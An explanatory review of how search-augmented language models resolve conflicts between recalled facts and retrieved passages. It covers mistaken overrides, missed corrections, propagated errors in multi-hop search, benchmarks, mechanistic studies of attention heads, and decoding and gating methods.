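# Memory versus retrieved evidence in search-augmented language models: when to override recall, and how early errors spread through multi-step search

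## How a search-augmented model answers a question

A search-augmented language model can look things up while it works on a question. It can use facts from its search results as well as the many facts it learned in training, which are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The two sources often agree. They conflict when the world has changed since training, when the model recalls something wrongly, or when a search returns a page that is outdated, false or about someone else. The answer then depends on which source the model relies on. If the question takes several searches, an early choice between the sources also determines what the model searches for next.

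### Memory and a single retrieval

*Parametric knowledge*, or memory, means the facts a model can state from its weights without looking anything up. A *closed-book answer* is one it gives from memory alone. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose vocabulary later work has largely adopted, distinguishes memory from contextual knowledge, which includes the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents that a search has added to the model's input. Those documents are the *retrieved evidence*.

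The simplest way to combine a model's memory with retrieved evidence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program runs once to pick the few passages that best match the question. The system puts these passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer.

Retrieving once often works for a question that one passage can settle. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions. It scored 13.4% closed-book (without retrieval) and 34.9% with one retrieval. The score is *exact match* (EM), the share of answers identical to the benchmark's own, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. One retrieval didn't help on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several linked facts. The model scored 25.0% without it and 23.5% with it.

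A *search agent* reasons, searches, reads the results and searches again until it gives an answer. Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to search this way, reached 41.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in the same comparison. Repeated searching alone does not explain this score, because Search-o1, which also searches in steps but without that training, scored 17.6% with the same underlying model, worse than no search at all. A model this small apparently has to learn how to use the extra searches.

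### The search loop

Wang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Erase to Improve*, write the agent's loop as a record that grows. Call the question $Q$, the model's action at step $i$ $a_i$, and the evidence that comes back $e_i$. The *state* at step $t$, written $s_t$, is the question plus every pair of action and evidence so far. After two rounds of searching, for example, it is:

$$s_2 = (Q, (a_0, e_0), (a_1, e_1))$$

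The first action is just a search query. Each later action has three parts in a fixed order: an observation about the latest evidence, a sub-answer (an interim conclusion) and a new query. The search tool turns the query into evidence $e_t$, and the system appends the new pair to the record:

$$s_{t+1} = (Q, (a_0, e_0), \dots, (a_{t-1}, e_{t-1}), (a_t, e_t))$$

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer in place of another query. The full record of the run is its *trajectory*.

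In this basic form, all passages and sub-answers stay in the record, so the model generates each later query with every earlier sub-answer in its input. The notation does not show whether a conclusion came from a passage or from the model's memory, and either kind can equally serve as the premise of the next search.

### One question, two hops

*Saddle Rash* is a cartoon whose only episode, a pilot, aired in 2002. "When was the creator of Saddle Rash born?" is a *multi-hop question* because answering it takes two facts, and the agent needs the first to know where to look for the second. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu et al., 2025) represents such a question as a chain of entities $v_0 \to v_1 \to \dots \to v_n$, in which the page about each entity contains the fact that leads to the next. Here $v_0$ is Saddle Rash, $v_1$ is its creator and $v_2$ is the creator's date of birth. The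 creator, whom the question doesn't name, is the *bridge entity* that links one hop to the next.

The creator is Loren Bouchard. Beck's *TV Review*, published around the time of the broadcast, credits Bouchard with the show and mentions *Home Movies*, an earlier series Bouchard co-created. The *gold answer*, which the benchmark's makers marked as correct, is October 10, 1969. Bouchard was born in 1969 or 1970, which fits that date but doesn't confirm the day.

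In a sound trajectory, the agent searches for the creator of Saddle Rash, finds a passage that names Bouchard, and records "Loren Bouchard" as its sub-answer. It then searches for Bouchard's birth date and answers from what it finds.

Two real trajectories in the appendix of *ReSeek* are messier. Search-R1 put the whole question into one search, received the passage that names Bouchard, and answered "1985", a year that appears in none of its passages. The second agent, trained with the paper's method to judge its search results, marked the first results as insufficient, searched for Bouchard's birth date, and gave the gold answer. The passages printed from that second search contain no birth date for Loren Bouchard, only one for Sylvain Bouchard, a Canadian speed skater, although *ReSeek* credits the search with supplying the date. Unless the printed passages are incomplete, the agent may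 well have answered from memory, even though the trajectory looks like a retrieval success.

Suppose the model wrongly recalls that Brendon Small created *Saddle Rash*. This error is invented, and no study reports it. The mistake is plausible because Small and Bouchard created *Home Movies* together. The model treats the first hop as settled and searches for "Brendon Small birth date". The search returns a correct biography with Small's correct birth date, February 15, 1975, and the model gives that date as its answer.

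The answer is wrong even though every passage in this trajectory is true. This is a *propagated error*, a later step that is wrong because the model built it on an earlier false claim. The agent never searched for the one fact it had wrong, so no passage contradicted the model's memory. If its first query had been "creator of Saddle Rash", the passage naming Bouchard would have contradicted that memory.

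*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same pattern with an example about a film. Reasoning from memory, a model wrongly identified Jim Abrahams as the director and then gave a birth date of February 25, 1940. A check after the reasoning had finished corrected the name but not the reasoning built on it. A correction therefore has to replace the false claim and remove whatever the model derived from it.

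### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues classify conflicts by where the two sides come from. In a *context-memory conflict*, text in the model's input contradicts what the model would answer from memory, as when it recalls Small but a passage names Bouchard. In an *inter-context conflict*, parts of the input contradict each other, as when one biography puts Bouchard's birth in 1969 and another in 1970. In an *intra-memory conflict*, the model's memory is inconsistent, so that with no passage involved it answers "Bouchard" to one wording of the question and "Small" to another. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses this division for conflicts between an agent's stored memories and its stored procedures.

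The survey gives two main causes of context-memory conflict. One is that facts change after the model's weights are fixed. The other is misinformation, which people can plant deliberately in pages that a system will retrieve. Retrieval can supply newer facts, but the outdated ones remain in the weights, so Xu and colleagues regard some conflict as unavoidable in RAG.

Whether a passage conflicts with memory depends on the model, since the passage about Bouchard contradicts a model that recalls Small but confirms one that recalls Bouchard. Experimenters therefore often start by recording a closed-book answer, which the model gives without any passages. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asks a model who directed an obscure film, records its answer (Gus Trikonis), and then asks again with a sentence that names David Nutter instead. Song and colleagues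 similarly test single links of a chain, using fill-in questions about each fact that the agent did not find by searching.

Intra-memory conflict complicates this procedure because a different wording might have drawn out a different answer. A single closed-book answer is therefore best treated as one sample of what the model might say. Researchers have studied this kind of conflict far less, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies.

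A conflict is also different from a *hallucination*, which *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) defines as output that departs from real-world facts or from the input. Search-R1's "1985" is a hallucination. Its passages stopped one hop short of the birth date and contained no rival date, so there was no visible conflict to resolve.

### Which source is right

To *override* is to replace a recalled answer, or a plan based on it, with what the evidence supports. Whether a model should do so depends on whether its memory is right and whether the evidence is right, neither of which it can observe directly.

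| | Evidence is right | Evidence is wrong or irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory is right** | Both sources support the right answer. | The model should keep its recalled answer. Giving it up for the retrieved one is a **mistaken override**. |
| **Memory is wrong** | The model should override. Keeping the recalled answer despite adequate contrary evidence is a **missed correction**. | Neither source supplies the right answer. The model should search again or abstain, that is, state that it cannot answer. |

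A missed correction occurs when a model recalls Small, reads a correct passage about Bouchard, and still answers Small. A mistaken override occurs when a model correctly recalls October 10, 1969, but retrieves the biography of the skater Sylvain Bouchard and switches to his birth date, April 12, 1970. The two situations look much the same to the model, which has a recalled answer and a passage that gives a different one. A model that always followed its passages would never miss a correction, but it would also accept every wrong date that a search returned. A low rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other.

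*RouteRAG* (2025) prints an example of the lower right cell, in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has to name the creator of an NBC sitcom, given one of its actors and the actor's role. The model recalled the wrong show, *That '70s Show*, and a wrong creator, Steven Molaro. It searched twice, both times for the creator of that show. It noted that neither search supported its guess, but answered "Steven Molaro" anyway. The mistake was to fall back on memory when the model could have searched for the actor instead. This is not strictly a missed correction, because no passage offered a better answer.

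The table applies to one claim at a time, so each hop in a trajectory can fall in a different cell. For example, a model can recall the wrong creator from memory and then give an accurate date for that person.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from a few public test sets. Besides EM, researchers often report F1, which gives partial credit for words an answer shares with the gold answer. The descriptions of the first three sets below are based on *CheckRLM* by Xu and colleagues.

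| Benchmark | What it asks | What the system searches |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (2018) | Questions that combine facts from several articles, amid distracting passages | Wikipedia |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) | Questions that follow links between articles to find the bridge entity | Wikipedia |
| MuSiQue (2022) | Chains of single-hop questions, built so that one isolated clue does not give the answer away | Wikipedia |
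| Bamboogle (2023) | A small set of hand-written two-hop questions, chosen because a web search engine did not answer them directly | Wikipedia or the web, depending on the study |
| BrowseComp (2025) | Questions that describe a hard-to-find target through several indirect clues | The live web |
| BrowseComp-Plus (2025) | Questions taken from BrowseComp | A fixed collection of web documents, with the supporting ones marked |

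A question's wording affects which mistakes an agent can make. Song and colleagues point out that a HotpotQA question usually states the steps needed to answer it. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" gives the agent three searches in order, and the Saddle Rash question gives it two. The agent hardly needs a plan, though it can still misidentify an intermediate person. BrowseComp describes the target only through a list of attributes, so the likelier early mistake is to settle on a candidate who fits some of them. Song and colleagues built a third type of benchmark, WebDetective, whose 200 questions contain neither kind of hint ("Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"). Its closed copy of Wikipedia shows each intermediate name only on the page before it in the chain.

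An agent's score depends on the documents it searches as well as the questions it is asked. Li and colleagues report that some well-known agents search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, others a 2019 copy, and others the live web. When they switched their own 7-billion-parameter agent from the 2018 copy to Google, its HotpotQA score rose from 38.9% to 44.2% with no change to the model. These differences make scores from different papers hard to compare, as does the possibility that a model already learned the answers in training.

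When a model searches an old copy of Wikipedia, the retrieved text can also be more out of date than the model's memory, contrary to the usual assumption. One passage that the Saddle Rash agent retrieved gives July 17, 2020, as the planned release date of a film based on Bouchard's series *Bob's Burgers*. The film came out in May 2022. A model trained after that may well recall the right date, in which case it would do better to ignore the retrieved one.

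## Which source wins when a passage contradicts memory

Researchers usually test which source a model follows by asking it a question without a passage, asking again with a passage that supports a different answer, and counting how often the model keeps its first answer, switches to the passage's answer or gives a third. Models nearly always switch in some experiments, but in others they often don't. Much of the difference comes from how the experimenters wrote the passage and what they asked the model to do with it.

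### Swapped names and fluent counter-evidence

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly from a genuine passage and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, where the original had Germany. They counted the new name as the correct answer and summarised the results as a *memorisation ratio*:

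$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes all other answers, so a model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

The main models were versions of T5 fine-tuned (trained further) to answer questions from a passage. A version fine-tuned on Natural Questions kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and one fine-tuned on news questions did so in up to 75%. On questions like those in training, this ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

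Much of this "memory" came from the fine-tuning itself. The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the fine-tuning data, but only 1.5% on questions with new answers. The models had also been trained on imperfect passages, and the worse those passages were, the more the models ignored the passages they were given later. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the 27.1% fell to 1.9%. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which have not been fine-tuned on one set of questions.

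Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, with better passages. They asked each model for an answer and background to support it, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. They dropped cases where either text failed to support its answer, or where the model's answer changed after it read its own background text. Each model then chose among the recalled answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". The resulting data is called ConflictQA.

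The models mostly followed the passages when every passage contradicted what the models remembered. With two such passages, the memorisation ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about individual people, places and works. It was between 2.6% and 44.9% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts to answer.

The coherence of the altered passages must explain a good part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. Xie and colleagues also gave their own models passages with swapped names, and this time the models often kept their recalled answers. ChatGPT, for example, still answered Washington, D.C. after reading "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where the swap had changed the name but left the other clues in place. The models were the same in both tests, and only the way of writing the passages changed. Differences between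 the two studies in models, questions and answer formats may also contribute to the disagreement.

Another test gave the models one passage supporting the recalled answer and one opposing it. ChatGPT's ratio on PopQA rose from 3.7% to 43.0%, and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 65.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the rise exaggerates it, because a model with no memory of the fact would split evenly between two equally convincing passages. The neutral ratio is therefore 50%, and ChatGPT fell below it. With two passages on each side, the ratios ranged from 54% to 76%, which is better evidence of a lean towards memory. The order of the passages could have a larger effect. Llama2-7B chose its recalled answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage did.

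### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

A model that answers "Germany" to the altered passage about the war is factually correct, and fails only if its task is to repeat what the passage claims. More often, a search system needs a true document to correct a wrong memory. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and supplied a real passage containing the right answer. For example, one model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and was then given a biography that correctly names cholera as the disease.

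Across six question sets, three open models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) kept their wrong answers from memory in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Misreading the passage caused far more errors. Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B gave the right answer only about 77% of the time on average, and in roughly a fifth of cases they replaced the old answer with a different wrong one. On HotpotQA, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.3% of cases, corrected it in 79.6% and made a new mistake in 19.0%.

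Models were 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a recalled answer when the contradicting passage also mentioned it, depending on the model and the question set. For example, one model recalled Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and kept that answer after reading a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. This could easily happen in a multi-hop search. If a model wrongly recalls Brendon Small as the creator of *Saddle Rash*, a page about *Home Movies* that names both Small and Loren Bouchard could make it more likely to keep that answer.

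Kortukov and colleagues then added the recalled answer to passages, after the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, this raised the share of cases in which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0%, and lowered the share it answered correctly from 90.3% to 77.3%. The test added only the name the model had recalled, so it doesn't show how much harm other stray names would do. Hiding the recalled answer where it already occurred lowered the rate of kept answers by at most 1.8 points and rarely raised the number of correct ones.

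Every passage in this study was right, so it measures missed corrections and leaves out mistaken overrides.

### What the task asks for

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They started with questions that have more than one accepted answer, each supported by a passage. They asked each question in several wordings to find the answer a model consistently gave. A passage supporting another accepted answer served as a plausible contradiction, and a language model rewrote passages to make implausible ones. For example, if a model answers that the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos were cut by a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

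The tasks differed in which source the model had to use:

- **Neither source in any depth.** The model copies a sentence from the passage. Contradictions made little difference here.
- **The passage only.** All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their memory, even though the instructions told them to ignore what they knew. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with it.
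- **Memory only.** The passage is there as a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.
- **Both.** The model has to report both answers and explain the disagreement. In one version it received a passage for each side, and GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of 59.7 when the opposing passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was not.

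The drop to 33.7% shows that an instruction to rely on memory often failed when the passage was believable. It does not measure factual error, because the memory-only task counts whichever answer the model favoured beforehand as correct, and the plausible alternative is also an accepted answer. Implausible passages did less harm, but much bad search evidence is plausible. If a search for Loren Bouchard's birth date returns the skater Sylvain Bouchard's instead, the wrong date looks just as believable.

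Sun and colleagues also tested repetition by comparing a passage that explained why the model's answer was wrong with one that repeated the original text to the same length. On passage-only questions, repetition helped about as much as explanation or more. The remaining errors tended to match the answer that appeared more often. Several copies of one web page might therefore sway a model much as independent sources would.

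Conflicts can also distort the scoring of these experiments. Many researchers have a language model compare answers with the gold answer. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the gold answer was "yes". The tested model answered yes, as the passage did, and repeated the passage's dangerous advice, such as filing the tooth with sandpaper. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was false, although it was only supposed to check for a match with the gold answer. Sun and colleagues switched most of their tasks to multiple choice for this reason.

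### One account of the conflicting results

Jeripity Venkata argues that the older studies disagree because they mixed up three situations (*regimes*), each dominated by a different factor. When a passage appears alone, its coherence should decide whether the model follows it. When the passage competes with an answer the model recalls, the strength of the memory should matter most, with monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often the subject appeared in training. When the instructions name a source, they should outweigh both coherence and memory strength.

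The test used 450 PopQA questions, each paired with one false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The prompt included the model's earlier answer from memory as a turn in the conversation, then stated that a new source disagreed. A smaller test on 100 questions varied the instructions. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

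| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

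The prediction about instructions holds up best. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly did not follow the document, while the two open-weight models often did. The consistent results for document-only instructions may depend on how simple the document is. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and multiple-choice answers, and found a large drop for GPT-5.2 on passage-only questions. A one-sentence document followed by a direct question is an easier test.

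There is reasonably good evidence for four of the five models that the strength of memory matters. For those four, each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's page views cut the odds of adopting the false answer by roughly a third. Gemini's rate barely changed between obscure and famous subjects, and the effect disappeared in some robustness checks. The way the experiment presented the model's earlier answer also mattered. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time when the user reported its earlier answer, and 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. A later section covers the separate question of how search agents treat their own earlier answers.

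Without any passage, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory for a passage to contradict. Models are also least likely to have learned about people and works with few page views. Part of the effect may therefore come from whether a model had learned a fact at all, rather than how strongly it had learned it. The main analysis did not control for this.

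The experiment did not directly test the claim about coherence, because every passage was one blunt sentence. The best evidence for that claim is still the comparison by Xie and colleagues, who tried both kinds of passage on the same models. Llama's results also contradicted the prediction that the strength of memory shouldn't matter when a passage appears alone. It followed the false sentence for 94.7% of obscure subjects but only 72.0% of famous ones. Some of the false sentences were absurd, including one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul, but most of the false sentences Llama did not follow were on questions it had answered correctly from memory.

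The account also misstates several of the studies it sets out to reconcile:

- It credits Longpre and colleagues with finding that seven models ignored the document 47% of the time. Their paper gives no such figure. It reports up to 20% for one training set and up to 75% for the other.
- It gives 96% as the rate at which models followed the passages of Xie and colleagues. That fits ChatGPT on PopQA, but the range across models was 84% to 98% there and 55% to 97% on StrategyQA.
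- It presents the contrast between one passage and passages on both sides as a disagreement between two papers. The reference for the supposed second paper leads back to the paper by Xie and colleagues, so both findings come from one study.
- It reports that memorisation falls below 3.6% when a model receives 50 to 100 passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, do report low memorisation with many passages, but they also mention 2% to 15% remaining after they altered every document. The lower figure can't hold for all their tests.

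Its discussion section also mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects as 94.6%, which is the figure for obscure ones. The figures from Sun and colleagues are correct. None of this undermines the new experiments, and the division into three situations is still a useful way to sort results. But the 49-point gap that the account opens with, between 47% and 96%, is not a real measurement.

### The competition inside the network

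The models in these studies are transformers, networks that build each prediction by adding many contributions to a running list of numbers. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current position, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. Much research links feed-forward layers to stored facts. Finally, the network gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

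Because the contributions add up, researchers can work out how far one head favours one answer over another. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did this with prompts stating that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. If $o_h$ is what head $h$ adds, and $u_w$ is the list of numbers the network uses to score the word $w$, then the head's push towards London is:

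$$d_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

A positive value favours the answer in the context, and a negative one favours memory. Yu and colleagues called heads that consistently favoured the context *in-context heads* and those that consistently favoured memory *memory heads*. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model with 384 heads, they multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed its effect. Over nearly 63,000 pairings of countries and false capitals, the model then gave the false capital 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%. Making the model favour memory was harder, and the effect did not always carry over to other kinds of fact.

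Whether an attention head promotes the answer from memory or from the context can depend on the passage. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off heads in Gemma-2b one at a time. They picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the conflict was a single false sentence. When the conflict was a coherent false paragraph, removing either of two of those heads lowered that probability instead. For one of them, the effect changed from an increase of 0.13 to a decrease of 0.17.

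Switching off more heads also didn't always help more. When shown the coherent paragraphs, the model gave its memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. With the top ten off, it was only 0.14, probably because changing an early head alters what the later ones receive.

The JuICE method selects attention heads whose effect is consistent across types of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. This keeps later heads from reacting to an already altered network. JuICE can strengthen the influence of either memory or context, but someone still has to decide which to strengthen for a given question.

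In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to favour memory. Seventeen of the 31 models also relied more on memory for facts about frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It reduced the use of memory by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family and increased it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

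Some models that appeared to follow the context had nothing to recall. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so their switching to a false author doesn't show that context overrode memory. The page-view results in the three-regime test have the same problem.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Replacing a plain question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the use of memory by up to 95 points, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 80). A coherent paragraph supporting the false answer made all 31 models more likely to give it, by a median of 19 points. This supports the argument about coherence, but unrelated text also changed the answers. In Pythia-2.8b, placing about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%.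 In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of filler reduced false answers by as much as 28 and 39 points.

Whether a model answers from memory or from context therefore varies with the prompt, so testing one prompt cannot establish a general tendency. A result from a single wording, such as the attention head that controlled which source Pythia-1.4b used, may not hold for other passages or questions.

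### Pushing the answer towards the passage

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, leave the network alone and adjust its output. Their method, *context-aware decoding*, works out the probability of each possible next word twice, with the passage and without it, and amplifies the difference. If $x$ is the question and the answer so far, and $c$ is the passage, the new probability of a word $y$ is:

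$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid c, x)^{1+\alpha}}{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model behaves as usual. A positive $\alpha$ raises the probability of words that the passage made more likely and lowers that of words the model would have produced without the passage.

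Suppose that only two answers are possible and each is a single word. The model strongly recalls one of them, and the passage supports the other. With invented probabilities and $\alpha = 1$, the calculation looks like this:

| | Recalled answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the passage | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability with the passage | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Score | 0.55² / 0.70 = 0.432 | 0.45² / 0.30 = 0.675 |
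| New probability | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The push changes the answer, which the passage alone did not do. If the model recalled Small and the passage correctly named Bouchard, the method has prevented a missed correction. But suppose the model correctly recalled October 10, 1969, and the passage was about the skater born on April 12, 1970. The same probabilities would then produce a mistaken override, because the formula doesn't account for whether the passage is true or about the right person.

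Tuning $\alpha$ doesn't solve this, because a smaller value would prevent some mistaken overrides but miss more corrections. AdaCAD, a later method, varies $\alpha$ according to how much the two sets of probabilities disagree, but they disagree by exactly the same amount in both cases above. Any rule based only on these probabilities has to treat the two cases the same way.

Context-aware decoding makes more sense when the passage is authoritative by definition, as in summarisation, where the output is supposed to match the source text. Shi and colleagues report a 14.3% gain in factuality for LLaMA on that task. Search results don't have this authority, and a later section covers when to accept them.

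### Varying the influence of memory

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, adjust the feed-forward layers while the model writes. They give each layer a gate, a number that makes its contribution larger or smaller. Leaving out the attention step, the calculation for layer $\ell$ is:

$$g_\ell = 2\,\sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + g_\ell\,F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running list of numbers that reaches the layer, $F_\ell$ is the layer's calculation, and $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are values that SPARK learns. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the gate lies between 0 and 2. The layer works as before when the gate is 1, contributes less when it is below 1, and contributes more when it is above 1. The gate depends on $h_\ell$, so it can differ between questions and between words.

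All gates start at 1, and the original model's weights never change. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and SPARK adjusts the gates to favour the answers that better match the reference, so nobody has to label when the model should use its memory.

On six question sets, SPARK raised the average F1 of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 67.0, but that of the larger Qwen3-8B only from 75.1 to 75.9. On a separate set of multi-hop questions with conflicts, it raised the larger model's exact-match score from 21.3% to 30.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the smaller model to 65.5 on the six sets, close to SPARK's result, but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 for SPARK.

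SPARK's gates seem to help because they vary between inputs. For comparison, Li, Huang and colleagues trained gates that turned memory up or down by the same amount for every input. On three of the question sets, the small model averaged 60.2 with these fixed gates, compared with 59.9 with no gates and 69.1 with SPARK's variable gates.

The six question sets can't show whether SPARK can tell good evidence from bad, because they are reading tests whose passages normally contain the right answer. A separate analysis is more relevant because it split conflicts by which source was right. On average, SPARK matched or beat the strongest competing method both when memory was right and when the passage was. From layer 15 onwards in the small model, the internal states for the two kinds of conflict were also further apart with SPARK than without it. The gates take these states as input, so they have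 information that the probabilities in context-aware decoding may lack, and they could in principle treat the two Bouchard cases differently.

It is less certain that the gates control memory specifically, because each gate scales everything its feed-forward layer contributes, and these layers do more than store facts. What the gates learn also depends on the conflicts in their training data, and Li, Huang and colleagues leave tests with noisier, real-world search results to future work.

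## Deciding to search and noticing a contradiction

In most of the experiments above, researchers gave the model the passage that contradicted its memory. A search agent has to find that passage itself. It must treat a remembered fact as uncertain enough to check, recognise when the results contradict the fact or don't answer the question, and act on this when it writes the final answer. It can fail at any of these steps, and a reader can't tell which one from the wrong answer alone.

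### Facts that agents don't think to check

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested whether agents check facts that nobody asked about. They collected cases in which a public figure died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended, and wrote two kinds of request about each. A direct request asks about the change itself, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026, is alive. An indirect request might ask which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book on programming languages, without naming Hoare, and an agent fails if it suggests inviting him.

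They kept an indirect request for a given model only if the model recommended the person in all three of its answers without search. If the agent stops recommending the person once search is on, it has probably learned of the change, although the search results may also have supplied other names that it recommended instead. Because every request kept depends on an outdated memory, the scores don't estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

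The table gives accuracy on the requests about deaths, with each provider's own search tool and a high setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked indirectly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 27.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 34.0 |
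| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 51.5 |

The median gap was 27.5 points. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the upper limit, but two of the six models exceeded it. At low effort, the median was 40.5 points. The gaps were smaller for people who had left office (15.0 points at high effort and 18.7 at low), perhaps because officeholders change routinely and models check them more readily.

To find the cause, Phukan and colleagues gave all the models the same search tool and read the trajectories. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least three quarters of the failures involving a death came from runs in which the agent either didn't search or searched only for other parts of the request, so no query could have revealed the death. Few of these failures, then, came from an agent trusting its memory over a passage it had retrieved.

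Higher effort helped almost entirely by making the models search when they otherwise would not have. GPT-5.4 rose from 35.5% to 94.5% with the common tool. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 60.0% at high effort because it did not search for 23% of the requests. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time, close to the other models. All the agents were given the date, their training cut-off and an instruction to search before answering time-sensitive questions, but that instruction works only if the model recognizes that a question about book forewords is time-sensitive.

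The invented *Saddle Rash* error has the same form, since the agent searches for Brendon Small's birth date without checking who created the show.

An agent that verified everything would need many searches, because a recommendation rests on unstated assumptions, such as that the person is alive, and every rejected candidate needs a replacement with assumptions of its own. Phukan and colleagues suggest checking facts according to how likely they are to have changed and how much the answer depends on them. Likelihood of change alone is a poor guide, because a person's death is unlikely but would rule out recommending them.

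### Predicting what a search will gain

An agent that searches selectively needs some estimate of what the next search would add. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, measured this by saving an agent's state and running it several times from the same point, with and without permission to search further. If $p_S(x)$ is the chance of a right answer from state $x$ with more searching and $p_T(x)$ the chance without it, the gain is:

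$$\Delta(x) = p_S(x) - p_T(x)$$

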